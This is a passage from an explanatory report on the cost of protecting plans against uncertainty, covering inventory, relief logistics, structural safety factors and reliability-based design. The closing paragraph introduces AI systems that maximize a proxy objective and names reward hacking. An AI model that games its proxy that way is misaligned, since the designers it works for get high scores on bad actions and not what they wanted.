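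Return to the shop that expects to sell 100 units a month, with actual demand anywhere from 80 to 120. Suppose customers now wait if the shop runs out. Each unit in storage costs h = $1 a month, and each unit a customer is waiting for costs p = $3 a month. Let s be the stock the shop would have at the end of month t if every forecast were right, and let Aₜ be the most by which total demand up to then can differ from the forecast. The worst-case cost for the month is the larger of

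h(s + Aₜ) and p(Aₜ − s).

The first amount rises with s and the second falls, so the best s makes them equal:

s = Aₜ(p − h)/(p + h).

For the shop, s is half of Aₜ. A planner can reach these stock levels by solving the ordinary problem with the demand in each month changed to

d̂ₜ + (Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁)(p − h)/(p + h),

where d̂ₜ is the forecast. Without a fixed charge for placing an order, the solution is a base-stock policy, which means that the shop orders whatever brings its stock up to a target level.

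The budget determines how quickly Aₜ grows. If the budget allows the worst case in every month, Aₜ rises by 20 each month and the modified demand is always 110. After a year of sales at the forecast level, the shop would have 120 extra units and would have spent $780 on storage, or 6.5% of the $12,000 it pays for the goods it sells. If the budget instead grows with the square root of the number of months, the modified demand starts at 110 and falls to about 101.5 by December. The extra stock reaches 35 units, and storage costs $292, or 2.4%.

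A shop that replans every month only ever carries out the first month of each plan, so it always tops up its stock to 110. If the storage cost h equals the cost p of making customers wait, the correction is zero and the robust plan matches the nominal one. If h is greater than p, the shop orders less than the forecast under the robust plan.

The planner can also choose the target by dynamic programming with an assumed distribution of demand. If that distribution peaks at 100 and falls steadily towards 80 and 120, the best target is 105.9. The table gives the average monthly cost of storage and waiting under three actual distributions.

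| Target stock | Clustered, as assumed | Evenly spread | Always 80 or 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (nominal) | $13.3 | $20.0 | $40.0 |
| 105.9 (assumed distribution) | $10.6 | $15.9 | $34.1 |
| 110 (robust) | $11.7 | $15.0 | $30.0 |

The robust target costs 10% more than the dynamic programming target if the assumed distribution is right. It costs 5% less if demand is evenly spread, and 12% less if demand is always at one of the extremes. In all three cases, it costs 12% to 25% less than the nominal target. But if demand were exactly 100 every month, a shop using the robust target would pay $10 a month for storage, while one using the nominal target would pay nothing.

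The robust target does well here partly because the range from 80 to 120 is correct and centred on the forecast. A shop that overestimates the range will hold too much stock, whatever the distribution.

A retailer with weekly deliveries needs a smaller buffer than one with monthly deliveries, but its van must drive more often. Jia and Schrotenboer (2026), in *The Distributionally Robust Cyclic Inventory Routing Problem*, plan deliveries and stock together on a repeating schedule. They minimize the worst expected cost over a set of distributions and add a chance constraint on service reliability. They prove that the worst distribution for stock costs puts all its weight on a limited number of demand values, as in the last column of the table. This lets them replace the uncertain problem with an ordinary one, which they solve by dividing the retailers into clusters and planning the routes and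 deliveries within each cluster.

### Waiting for a forecast and spreading over roads

Relief agencies have to position stock before they know where the demand will be. For the typhoon in the Philippines, Kilb and colleagues also calculated when to send water from the United States, which takes 24 hours. Sending it 49 hours before landfall would have left an expected 29% of demand unmet, because the storm might turn away from the chosen sites. Waiting until 25 hours before landfall would have reduced this to 20%. Waiting until one hour before would have reduced it to 9%, but the water would have arrived 23 hours after landfall.

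Kilb and colleagues recommend sending the water 25 hours ahead, but this depends on their choice to count one hour of delay as equal to one percentage point of unmet demand. The total scores, where lower is better, are 96 for 25 hours, 97 for 13 hours and 98 for 1 hour. Weighting unmet demand about 30% more heavily would make sending it 1 hour ahead the best option.

Once the supplies are in place, the main danger is that the storm blocks a road. Kilb and colleagues' method alternates between two models. The first finds the cheapest delivery plan, and the second looks for the roads whose disruption would hurt that plan most and raises their cost. After a few rounds of replanning with the higher costs, the trucks are spread over more roads.

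In the typhoon case, three rounds cut truck trips on the central highway corridor out of Manila from 109 to 38. Traffic rose from 1 truck to 25 on a western route and from 18 to 61 on an eastern route. One eastern road still carried 22 trucks, but it was independent of the central highway, so a single blockage could not stop both.

Kilb and colleagues call the resulting delay modest and attribute this to the road network, which had other routes of similar length. They argue that the price of robustness depends on the network and the data rather than on robust optimization itself. Suppose the fastest road takes 60 minutes and a planner sends half the trucks another way. If the alternative takes 66 minutes, the average trip becomes 5% longer. If the only alternative takes 150 minutes, the average trip becomes 75% longer, although the protection against a blocked road is the same.

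Kilb and colleagues' method diverts trucks only if the penalty for concentrating them on one road is larger than the cost of the detour. If the detour is long and the penalty moderate, the trucks stay on the main road and the plan remains exposed. Kilb and colleagues therefore recommend that planners always calculate the price of robustness for their own network.

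## Structures: safety factors against reliability-based design

Structural engineers have traditionally made every part stronger than its expected load requires, by the same factor. Reliability-based design instead gives each part as much extra strength as the uncertainty about it requires. In the two clearest comparisons, this saved 6% of the weight without making failure more likely, but the method relies on small probabilities that are hard to know.

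### Load, strength and the reliability index

A part's load is the force it has to carry, and its strength is the largest force it can carry without failing. The deterministic safety factor is strength divided by load, using a single value for each. Aircraft builders settled on 1.5 in the 1930s, when it matched the ratio of breaking strength to yield strength in their usual aluminium alloy. According to the civil engineer Galambos, safety factors evolved from research and from the successes and failures of past structures. A safety factor, like a radiotherapy margin, does not measure how likely failure is.

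The failure probability is the chance that the load exceeds the strength. If load and strength are independent and normally distributed, this chance depends only on the reliability index:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / standard deviation of the difference.

The standard deviation of the difference is √(σ_S² + σ_L²), where σ_S and σ_L are the standard deviations of the strength and the load. The failure probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −β. It is 1% at β = 2.33 and one in a million at β = 4.75.

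Engineers often express uncertainty as scatter, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. If n is the ratio of mean strength to mean load, and c_S and c_L are the two scatters, then

β = (n − 1) / √(n²c_S² + c_L²).

Latcha and Der Hovanesian (1992), in *Links between the factor-of-safety and the reliability methods of design*, derived relationships of this kind so that engineers could add data on scatter to an ordinary deterministic analysis.

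### Two parts with the same safety factor

Suppose a machine fails if either of two parts fails. Both parts carry a mean load of 100, and their strengths have a scatter of 5%. The load has a scatter of 20% for part A and 5% for part B. A safety factor of 1.5 gives each part a mean strength of 150, so the reliability index β is 2.34 for part A and 5.55 for part B.

| Design | Mean strengths (A, B) | Total strength | A fails | B fails | Either fails |
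| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety factor of 1.5 | 150, 150 | 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 100 |
| Same safety, less strength | 151, 124 | 275 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 770 | 1 in 100 |
| Same strength, more safety | 171, 129 | 300 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 1,350 |

The design in the middle row is as safe as the first but has 8% less total strength. Part B is 26 units weaker, which adds little risk, and part A is about one unit stronger to offset that risk. The exact minimum, with strengths of about 152 and 122, saves only slightly more. A nominal design would give each part a strength of 100 and would fail three times in four. Relative to that design, the price of robustness in total strength is 50% with the safety factor and 38% with the reliability-based strengths.

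The last design keeps the total strength at 300 and fails about 13 times less often than the first. The 8% saving and the 13-fold gain in safety both measure the same inefficiency, so a study that holds weight constant will tend to report a much more impressive number than one that holds safety constant.

### Searching for the lightest safe design

Reliability-based design optimization is a form of chance-constrained optimization that minimizes weight or cost subject to a limit on the failure probability. This probability is usually much harder to calculate than in the two-part example. A wing, for instance, can fail in many ways, and each stress calculation may require a long simulation.

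Engineers commonly estimate the failure probability with the first-order reliability method (FORM). They convert the uncertain quantities into independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then look for the failure point closest to the origin. This point is the most probable combination of values that makes the structure fail, and its distance from the origin is β. FORM treats the boundary between safety and failure as flat at that point, so the failure probability again depends only on β.

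For part A with a mean strength of 150, the most probable failure occurs when load and strength are both about 144. The load is then 2.19 standard deviations above its mean and the strength 0.82 below, so by Pythagoras the distance from the means is 2.34 standard deviations. FORM is exact here because the failure boundary is flat, but it gives only an approximation when the boundary curves.

The traditional algorithm is a double loop, in which an outer loop proposes designs and an inner loop runs FORM on each. *Surrogate-assisted reliability-based design optimization* (2019) names two popular versions and notes that both can require many evaluations. The reliability index approach calculates β for each design and compares it with a target. The performance measure approach fixes the distance at the target and checks whether the worst point at that distance is still safe. For a linear constraint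 with independent normal data, this check is the same as the ellipsoidal protection of the antenna, with Ω equal to the target β.

Sequential methods avoid the nested search by updating safety factors between ordinary optimizations. Suppose the target for part A is β = 3 and the first design has a mean strength of 100. The worst point at distance 3 has a load of 158 and a strength 3.6% below its mean, so the next design needs a mean strength of 158/0.964, or about 164. Repeating the calculation at the new design gives 164.9, which is already the final answer.

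The best-known method of this type is sequential optimization and reliability assessment (SORA). Liu (2016) tested its accuracy, efficiency and convergence because engineers had used it for more than a decade without a comprehensive theoretical study. *Benchmark study of numerical methods for reliability-based design optimization* (Aoues and Chateauneuf, 2010) compares ways to solve reliability-based problems, because it was unclear which of the many competing formulations to choose. It does not measure how much weight a reliability-based design saves over one with a safety factor.

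### A beam and a truss at equal safety

In *Approximate Probabilistic Optimization Using Exact-Capacity-Approximate-Response-Distribution (ECARD)*, Acar, Kumar and colleagues first designed a beam, fixed at one end, with the aircraft load factor of 1.5. It could fail by breaking or by bending too far, with a total failure probability of about 0.27%. The lightest beam they then found with the same failure probability weighed 6% less.

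The loads explain the saving. The beam carried a vertical load with a mean of 1,000 lb and a sideways load with a mean of 500 lb, each with a standard deviation of 100 lb. A factor of 1.5 therefore covers a vertical load five standard deviations above the mean, but a sideways load only two and a half above it. The reliability-based beam was wider and shallower, at 2.62 by 3.60 inches instead of 2.28 by 4.41, which made better use of the material against the sideways load.

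Acar and colleagues also redesigned a truss of ten aluminium bars. Its weight fell from 1,497.6 to 1,407.1 lb, again a 6% reduction, while the failure probability stayed at 4.1%. In the original truss, three thin bars made up only 1% of the weight but accounted for over three-quarters of the failure probability. Adding about 31 lb of metal to these bars cut their combined failure probability from 3.2% to 1.1%, which allowed the heavy bars to be thinner and slightly more likely to fail.

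These are clean comparisons, but both structures are textbook examples with very high failure probabilities. The researchers estimate that a typical transport aircraft structure has a failure probability of about one in ten million. A 6% saving at a failure probability of 0.27% or 4.1% does not establish what the saving would be at that level.

Their paper is mainly about a way to find such designs with less computation. Aviation rules require builders to test how much stress their materials can bear, so the distribution of material strength is fairly well known, but the distribution of stress in flight is not. The method therefore replaces the stress distribution with a single characteristic stress that gives the same failure probability, and approximates how this stress changes as the design changes. The resulting beam was 0.2% heavier than the true optimum, and the truss was 0.8% heavier.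 Optimizing the truss took only five rounds of failure-probability calculations.

### Satellites and a cantilever

Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, maximized the lifetime of a telecommunication satellite, meaning how long its propellant can keep it in position. The satellite shares a rocket with another satellite. The two limits that matter in the nominal design are on how much propellant the satellite can carry and how long it takes to reach its final orbit. The table compares reliability-based design against using safety margins of one, two or three standard deviations on these limits.

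| Design | Lifetime | Propellant limit violated | Time limit violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 20.43 years | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Reliability-based | 20.09 years | 0.26% | 0.00% |
| Margins of 1 standard deviation | 20.08 years | 16.4% | 17.7% |
| Margins of 2 standard deviations | 19.74 years | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Margins of 3 standard deviations | 19.41 years | 0.01% | 0.00% |

The price of robustness is 1.7% for the reliability-based design and 5.0% for the design with the largest margins. Sapin and colleagues treat these two designs as equally reliable, although the one with the largest margins allows fewer violations. The reliability-based design and the design with the smallest margins have almost the same lifetime, so comparing them shows how safety differs at nearly equal performance.

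The table probably makes margins look worse than they are. To violate the propellant limit only 0.26% of the time, a design would normally need a mean propellant use about 2.8 standard deviations below the limit. Such a design also satisfies a margin of two standard deviations, so the search with that margin should have found a lifetime of at least 20.09 years, but it found only 19.74. Either the scatter is much smaller in the reliability-based design, or the search with margins stopped before it reached the best design.

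The reliability-based search also took about 100 times as long per step. At each step, it ran the full satellite model 40 times, fitted a simple approximation to the results and drew 10,000 random cases from that approximation.

*Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) compares two designs for a three-dimensional cantilever, a reliability-based one with a limit on the failure probability and a robust one without. The reliability-based design used more material and failed in 1.2% of simulations, slightly above its 1% limit, while the robust design failed in 4.7%. Because the designs differed in both weight and safety, these figures cannot show which method uses material more efficiently.

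### Small probabilities and the tails of distributions

The figure of 1 in 70 million for part B depends on the assumption that load and strength stay normally distributed far from their means, where there are hardly any data. The loads might instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed towards high values and which Acar and colleagues assumed for the truss. If the loads keep the same mean and standard deviation, part A's failure probability at a safety factor of 1.5 then rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 40. Part B's rises from 1 in 70 million to about 1 in 100,000, an increase of more than 600 times.

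The tail also affects how much strength a part needs to meet a target. The table gives the safety factor required if the part's strength is normally distributed with a scatter of 5%.

| Permitted failure probability | Normal load, 5% scatter | Normal load, 20% scatter | Gumbel load, 20% scatter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 1.82 | 2.39 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 3.14 |

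Choosing the wrong distribution changes the required strength by 10% at a target failure probability of 1 in 100, and by 50% at 1 in a million. Patnaik, Pai and Coroneos (2009), in *Reliability-Based Design Optimization of a Composite Airframe Component*, found that the weight of their component grew without bound as the failure probability approached zero.

A hundred load measurements would probably reveal the skew of a Gumbel distribution, but they would contain almost no direct evidence about a one-in-a-million load. Simulation cannot supply that evidence, because it only draws from the distribution the engineer assumed. Its estimates also become imprecise for rare events. The 0.01% in the satellite table, for example, corresponds to one violation in 10,000 draws.

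Elishakoff (1991), in *Essay on reliability index, probabilistic interpretation of safety factor, and convex models*, showed how sensitive the calculated reliability of a model structure can be. He also analysed the same structure with a convex model, a kind of uncertainty set, and regarded such models as a complement to probabilities when information is limited.

The relative safety of two designs may be easier to establish than the failure probability of either. Acar, in *Aircraft Structural Safety*, optimized a wing and tail with limited stress data and compared the safety, but not the weight, of the reliability-based and deterministic designs. Errors in the data had little effect on the ratio of the two failure probabilities. The designs were also so similar that a small redistribution of the safety allowances could turn one into the other.

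The two-part example only partly supports this. With Gumbel loads instead of normally distributed ones, the failure probability rises from 1% to about 2.5% for the safety-factor design and 2.7% for the lighter design meant to match it, so the two remain nearly equal. But the design with the same total strength as the safety-factor design was 13 times as safe under normally distributed loads, and is only about three times as safe under Gumbel loads. Much of its calculated advantage therefore depended on the assumed tail of the load distribution.

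### Mistakes and unplanned reserves

Reliability calculations usually leave out human error, such as a misread drawing or a bad weld. Suppose a manufacturing mistake removes 20% of part B's strength. With the original mean strength of 150, the part then fails about once in 190 cases. With a mean of 124, it fails more than half the time. The extra strength that seemed unnecessary in the reliability calculation would have prevented most of these failures.

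A safety factor can also cover mistakes in the calculation. If the scatter of part B's load is 10% rather than 5%, the machine with the safety factor still fails about 1 time in 100, while the lighter machine fails about 1 time in 35. Acar's result therefore does not hold for an error that mainly affects the part that was made weaker. The nominal truss, which had no material to resist a stray load, is an extreme case of optimization removing a reserve that nothing in the model required.

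According to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, engineers rarely know the stresses in real structures, and they generally never learn how large such reserves of strength are because most structures never collapse. Acar, Kale and Haftka calculated that a safety factor of 1.5 on its own corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Airliners fail far less often than that, so much of their safety must come from other measures, including cautious assumptions about materials. An engineer who reduces the safety factor without modelling these measures could overestimate or underestimate the resulting safety.

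One reply is to keep a minimum safety factor. In the two-part example, a minimum of 1.3 still saves 6.6% of total strength at the original failure probability, compared with 8% for the lighter design in the table. If part B's load scatter then turns out to be 10%, the machine fails about 1 time in 65 instead of 1 in 35. Muller and Schmid, two US Air Force engineers, took a similar view in 1978. They expected reliability methods to spread but thought some safety factor would still be needed because it covers many contingencies.

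Another option is to reduce the uncertainty instead of adding strength. If better load predictions cut part A's load scatter from 20% to 15%, its mean strength could fall from 150 to about 139 at the same failure probability. Acar found that certification tests improved aircraft safety more than larger safety factors did, that even a small reduction in errors improved it more than the tests, and that reducing variability was more effective still. In *Effects of Structural Tests on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Haftka and Kim modelled how the number of tests on material samples and structural elements affects the final distribution of the failure stress.

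### Calibrated factors and the cost of failure

Design codes offer much of the benefit of reliability-based design without requiring a probability calculation for every structure. *Estudo do Efeito de Incertezas na Otimização Estrutural* (Gomes, 2010) explains that a code committee chooses safety factors aiming for a target reliability index. In the two-part example, a committee could prescribe a factor of 1.51 for the more variable type of load and 1.24 for the other, and engineers would get the 8% saving with ordinary calculations. The committee can also set the target to match the calculated reliability of existing structures that have performed well. Some of the error then cancels, because the same assumptions about tails affect both the target and the calculated reliability of new designs.

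Such factors still don't determine how much safety is worth paying for. Risk-based design does this by minimizing total expected cost, which is the cost of building plus each failure's probability times its cost. Suppose a unit of strength costs $1, a failure of part A costs $1,000 and a failure of part B costs $100,000. The table compares the risk-based optimum with the cheapest design that has the same total failure probability, and with the design based on the original safety factor.

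| Design | Mean strengths (A, B) | Building cost | Expected cost of failure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-based | 151, 134 | $285 | $11 | $296 |
| Reliability-based | 154, 123 | $276 | about $220 | about $500 |
| Safety factor of 1.5 | 150, 150 | $300 | $10 | $310 |

The reliability-based design is 3% cheaper to build than the risk-based one, but its total expected cost is about 70% higher because it weights both failures equally. Even the crude safety factor does much better than the reliability-based design, because it happens to protect the part whose failure is expensive.

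Beck and Gomes, in *On the Effects of Uncertainty and Risk on Structural Design Optimization*, found the same pattern in several example structures. They first calculated the risk-based optimum, then used its total failure probability as the limit in the reliability-based method. At equal safety, the reliability-based designs were cheaper to build but had higher total expected costs whenever different kinds of failure had different costs. They also used the optimum's safety factors in a deterministic method and got the same result. The second comparison holds the safety factors constant, but not the weight or the failure probability.

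The remedy is to set a separate limit for each failure mode. Gomes found that the deterministic method reaches the risk-based optimum only with the right safety factor for each mode. The reliability-based method likewise needs the right failure probability for each mode when the modes have different costs. But finding these values generally requires solving the risk-based problem first.

Risk-based design is also more sensitive to the tails, because it multiplies a small, uncertain probability by a large cost. If part B's load follows a Gumbel distribution, the part's expected failure cost in the risk-based design is well above the calculated $2. In *On the Robustness of Structural Risk Optimization with Respect to Epistemic Uncertainties*, Beck, Gomes and Bazan (2012) accept that calculated failure probabilities partly reflect the analyst's beliefs, so they look for designs whose total expected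 cost is less sensitive to errors in those beliefs. These designs cost more than the ordinary risk-based optimum.

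## What makes protection cheap or expensive across the cases

The measured prices of robustness range from slightly below zero to over 500%. *Optimal Electric Bus Depot Charging* (Widmer, Pinter and colleagues, 2026) reports a price near the low end. In its charging plans for four Swiss depots, protection against trips that use 10% more energy than expected raised the electricity cost by less than 0.1%. The table lists this result with the main figures from the other cases.

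| Case | Protected against | Price | Measured by | What the nominal plan suffered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar household | less sun than forecast | −1.1% | cost on the next year's weather | overdrew solar power by 42% at the worst hour |
| Bus charging | 10% higher energy use | under 0.1% | electricity cost | not reported |
| Truss | stray loads of up to 10% | 0.2% | compliance under the main load | compliance over 3,000 times as high |
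| NETLIB problems | 1% data errors | median 0.3%, highest 5.1% | objective value | could become infeasible |
| Polish power grid | wind forecast errors | under 1% | generating cost | two lines overloaded half the time |
| Knapsack | 10% weight errors, with a 0.6% risk | 1.5% | value of the load | overloaded about half the time |
| Satellite | design uncertainties | 1.7% | lifetime | broke each main limit half the time |
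| Factories and warehouse | demand 20% off forecast | 4%, with recourse | cost at forecast demand | no fixed plan was feasible |
| Lung tumour | irregular breathing | 5% | dose to the lung | underdosed over 4% of the tumour |
| Vehicle routes | demand up to 20% higher | median 5.4% | distance | could leave a median of 6.7% of demand unmet |
| PILOT4 | 2% data errors | 7.1% | objective value | one constraint failed half the time at 0.1% errors |
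| Electricity buying | bad market prices | about 15% | worst-case cost | nothing: it was cheaper in simulations |
| Distillation column | 28 operating scenarios | 5% adjustable, 39% fixed | running cost in the worst scenario | no workable setting in 7 to 15 scenarios |
| Antenna | 0.1% setting errors | 260% to 510% | sidelobe level | sidelobes over 5,000 times the design value |

These percentages are not comparable across fields, because a 5% higher lung dose and a 5% longer route are different kinds of loss, and several of the figures leave out problems that had no protected plan.

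### Small moves from a smooth optimum

If the cost of a plan changes smoothly and the best plan is not pressed against a constraint, the cost curve is flat at that plan. A small move δ away from the best plan x\* then changes the cost C by

C(x\* + δ) − C(x\*) ≈ ½C″(x\*)δ²,

where C″ is the curvature. The risk R is usually not flat at the same point, so it changes by about R′(x\*)δ. Halving the move halves the reduction in risk but cuts the cost to a quarter.

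Suppose the shop whose customers wait when it runs out faces monthly demand that is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 units. A stock of 110 units minimizes the average monthly cost of storage and waiting at $15, but the shop then runs out in 25% of months. Stocking two units beyond 110 adds $0.20 to the cost and reduces the chance of running out to 20%. Stocking four beyond 110 adds $0.80 and reduces it to 15%. Stocking ten beyond 110 prevents all shortages but adds $5.

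Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, proved a more general result for plans based on a sample of past data. In their robust problem, an imaginary opponent replaces the observed distribution P with a less favourable one, Q, but pays a penalty for moving away from the data:

maximize over x the minimum over Q of E_Q[f(x, Y)] + H(Q, P)/δ.

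Here f is the reward, Y is the uncertain quantity, E_Q is the average under Q, and H measures how far Q is from P. A larger δ makes the penalty smaller and the plan more cautious. When δ is small and H is suitably scaled, this is almost the same as maximizing the average reward minus δ/2 times its variance.

The theorem assumes a smooth, concave reward. With a large sample and a small δ, protection changes the results on new data by about

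- average reward: −½Kδ²
- variance of the reward: −2Kδ

where K is a positive number that depends on the problem. K is large when a change of plan greatly alters the variance but hardly alters the average. Dividing one change by the other shows that the variance falls by 4/δ for each unit of average reward lost. That is 40 at δ = 0.1 and 400 at δ = 0.01.

Gotoh and his co-authors tried this on a choice among ten industry portfolios, using only 50 months of returns. By their resampling estimate, δ = 3 reduced the variance by 42% and expected utility by 0.07%. On their utility scale, a monthly return near zero has a utility near −1, so 0.07% of utility is worth about 0.07 percentage points of return a month, or 0.8 points a year. Many investors would notice that loss but accept it for a 42% lower variance.

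*InFlow* (2026), a study of seasonal energy storage with uncertain water inflow, found a similar pattern. Over 3,000 simulated years, a mildly cautious policy raised the average cost by 0.2% and lowered the average cost of the worst tenth of years by 4.2%. With the caution parameter 2.5 times as high, the average cost rose by 4.6% and the bad-year cost fell by 11.2%. The bad-year savings were 2.7 times as large, but the increase in average cost was about 23 times as large, an even steeper rise than the square of δ would give. The theorem applies only to small amounts of protection, and planners who go well beyond them can raise their average cost a lot for little extra safety.

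### Corners of a linear program

The optimum of a linear program is normally at a corner, where several constraints bind and the objective is not flat. Adding a buffer to one of these constraints worsens the objective by the buffer's size times the constraint's shadow price, which is the value of one more unit of capacity. The loss therefore grows in proportion to the buffer from the start. Bertsimas and Sim's theorem on the marginal price of protection applies this rule to Γ.

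In the loading example, one unit of capacity is worth about 0.5, so a one-unit buffer lowers the value of the load by 0.7%, and a two-unit buffer lowers it by about twice as much. The first part of the buffer removes the most risk for a given loss of value. With independent, uniform weight errors, a buffer of 0.58 units is one standard deviation. It lowers the value by 0.4% and reduces the chance of overloading from 50% to 16%. Another 0.58 units lower the value by about the same amount and reduce the chance from 16% to 2%.

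A constraint with slack has a shadow price of zero, so protecting it does not worsen the objective until the slack runs out. Widmer and colleagues say this is why the price of robustness was low at the bus depots, where the protective constraint had no effect on many trips. The price rose faster at the largest depot, which had 35 buses, than at the smallest, which had seven.

The model's cost accounting also keeps the measured price low. Each bus must end the day with at least as much charge as it started with, assuming its trips use the expected energy. It can therefore carry a larger reserve from one day to the next, and the daily bill never includes the cost of building up that reserve. The 0.1% figure also applies only to the nominal scenario, so it leaves out the extra electricity the buses would need if their consumption rose by 10%.

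All-or-nothing decisions, such as delivery routes, follow neither rule, because their price rises in steps.

### Alternatives, independence and capacity

Protection also sacrifices little performance when many plans are nearly as good as the best one, because some of them are likely to be safer. The Polish power grid seems to have many such near-optimal plans. Kilb and colleagues argue that this is common in transport networks, where many combinations of routes and depots give almost the same delivery time.

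Protection requires a smaller buffer when errors are independent, because they partly cancel. If each item's weight may be up to 10% off, a load of 100 items needs a buffer of about 1.3% of its expected weight to be 99% safe, while a load of ten needs about 4%. Errors cancel little when they share a cause or when a constraint has few uncertain coefficients, like those in PILOT4.

Recourse can matter more than either in lowering the price of robustness, as the distillation column shows. Scarce capacity increases that price because it raises the shadow price of every buffer, and in the tightest delivery fleets it left no feasible protected plan.

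Protection was expensive for the electricity buyers in *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* because their nominal plan relied heavily on exports. Under that plan, they built more solar capacity than the clean-energy rules required and sold surplus power to pay for part of it. Protection against low export prices made the extra capacity less attractive, and the buyers had no equally profitable use for the surplus. At a moderate level of protection, they still built much of the solar capacity but exported less, so more midday solar power went to waste.

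The study's uncertainty set probably made protection look more expensive than it needed to be. It allowed purchase prices to rise and sale prices to fall in the same future, although a general rise in electricity prices would raise both. In some hours, the "high" price forecast was below the central one, but the researchers still counted the difference as a possible rise. The cost increase of about 15% also includes the effect of the worst-case prices themselves. At forecast prices, the cost rose by about 12% at Γ = 40%.

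An uncertainty set can be so wide that protection rules out every improvement. Sturt gives a small example of a store whose best past product range earned $21 per customer. The sales data were consistent with so many models of customer behaviour that no new range was guaranteed to earn more. Suppose the manager knows the customers well and so believes that the past range earns within 30% of the best possible. Once the models that contradict this belief are excluded, a new range is guaranteed to earn at least 5.2% more. If the belief is wrong, switching to that range loses at most 2.4%.

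Statistical conventions can have the same effect. Planners often choose an uncertainty set that contains the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. In the portfolio test, these levels corresponded to a δ of 55 to 63, whereas Gotoh and colleagues judged a value between 2 and 5 reasonable. All three levels gave very similar, extremely cautious portfolios. Safe approximations can also waste performance, and in the 14-bus power network they accounted for most of the scenario plan's price of robustness.

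When protection greatly worsens expected performance, changing the system may work better than changing the plan. Gotoh and colleagues (2026) show in an inventory example that contracts allowing returns improve the trade-off between expected cost and sensitivity to a wrong model.

### The quality of the evidence

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers chose how much uncertainty to cover, and few measured it. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) makes clear that the user has to specify the uncertainty set. That choice affects the price of robustness. PILOT4's price roughly doubles if the data may be off by 2% instead of 1%, so a price means little unless the level of uncertainty is reported with it.

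Many test problems are artificial. Goerigk and Maher (2018), in *Generating Hard Instances for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, describe drawing numbers at random from a uniform distribution as the standard approach. Problems made this way may well have many near-equal plans and errors that cancel, which would make the price of robustness look low. Goerigk and Maher searched for difficult problems and found some that took up to 500 times as long to solve. They were looking for long computing times, not high prices of robustness, but their results show how much a random sample can miss. *Benchmarking Problems for Robust Discrete Optimization* (2022) adds that many researchers have to rebuild problem generators themselves, which makes their results harder to compare.

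Studies have relied less on real data. *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) criticizes the field for choosing uncertainty sets mainly for their theoretical properties, and compares six kinds of set built from Chicago traffic records. Fairbrother and colleagues found that the methods they tested ranked in much the same order on Chicago data as on artificial data, but they compared performance guarantees, not prices of robustness.

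Most of the studies also introduce a method and test it themselves. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014), for example, reports that its uncertainty sets "significantly outperform" traditional techniques. This may be true, but researchers who test their own method also choose the problems and the rival methods. Subramanyam and colleagues found that a suitable uncertainty set could keep the average extra cost of vehicle routes to about 2% over 74 problems, but they had first made every vehicle 10% larger. The procurement study is a useful exception, since it reports that its protected plans cost more even in the worst 5% of simulations.

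Of these weaknesses, random test problems and the omission of infeasible cases probably make the measured price of robustness too low, while wide uncertainty sets and crude approximations make it too high. It is hard to say which effect is larger overall, so the table is better evidence about what makes the price high or low than about a typical price.

The 2010 survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* described studies of the price of robustness as "largely empirical" and asked for theory that would explain when that price is low. But most of the empirical work consists of calculations on models. Only a few tests used records that had not been used in planning, such as the fifth patient's breathing, later stock returns and the next year's sunshine in Kyushu.

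### When the protected plan costs less

The Kyushu household is the clearest case of a negative realized price, with savings of over 1.1%. The battery may explain part of these savings, which Tanaka and colleagues present as a success for caution. The robust plan assumed little sun and sent nearly all the solar power straight to the household's appliances, while the nominal plan put some into the battery, which wastes 20% of the energy. Tanaka and colleagues also compared their robust plans only with the nominal plan, so a simpler precaution, such as lowering the sunshine forecast by a fixed percentage, might have saved just as much.

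There is a more general reason why caution can pay on average. A plan based on a small sample partly reflects accidents in that sample, and these errors reduce the average reward on new data. Protection can make the plan less sensitive to them. In the theorem of Gotoh, Kim and Lim, this effect adds

ρδ/(2n)

to the average reward, where n is the number of observations and ρ can be positive or negative. If ρ is positive, a small enough δ raises the average reward. Balancing this term against the loss of ½Kδ² gives a largest possible gain of about ρ²/(8Kn²), so doubling the amount of data cuts the gain to a quarter.

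Protection improved average performance in one of the two tests on real data and lowered it in the other. In a model for diagnosing breast cancer, δ = 0.2 improved the average log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicts, by 1.1% and reduced its variance by 33%. In the portfolio test, every level of protection lowered the average utility, even though the investor had only 50 months of data.

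If ρ is negative, a slightly optimistic plan does better on average than the nominal one. Gotoh and colleagues (2026) point out that such plans are also more sensitive to model errors. A better average result therefore does not prove that a plan is more robust.

Protection is more likely to be worth its cost when the model is wrong in the direction the planner feared. In *InFlow*, the more cautious storage policy cost 4.6% more on average when the model was right. When dry-season inflow was 40% lower than the model assumed, the policy cost no more on average and still reduced costs in bad years.

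The electricity buyers' protected plans cost about 8% to 14% more on average than the nominal plan. The simulated prices were mild, partly because almost every price path started from a random mixture of the same six forecasts, which is less extreme than the most extreme forecast in it.

Average cost is also a poor way to judge a decision that a planner makes only once or twice. Kilb and colleagues note that large disasters are infrequent, so a relief agency's good and bad outcomes may never average out. For such an agency, a protected plan can be the better choice even if it costs more on average.

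## How AI optimization is deliberately weakened and what that costs

The planners in the earlier cases were unsure about demand, weather or material strength, but they knew what they wanted to minimize. Designers of AI systems often lack a reliable objective. Their systems maximize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and the actions that score highest may be bad ones, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

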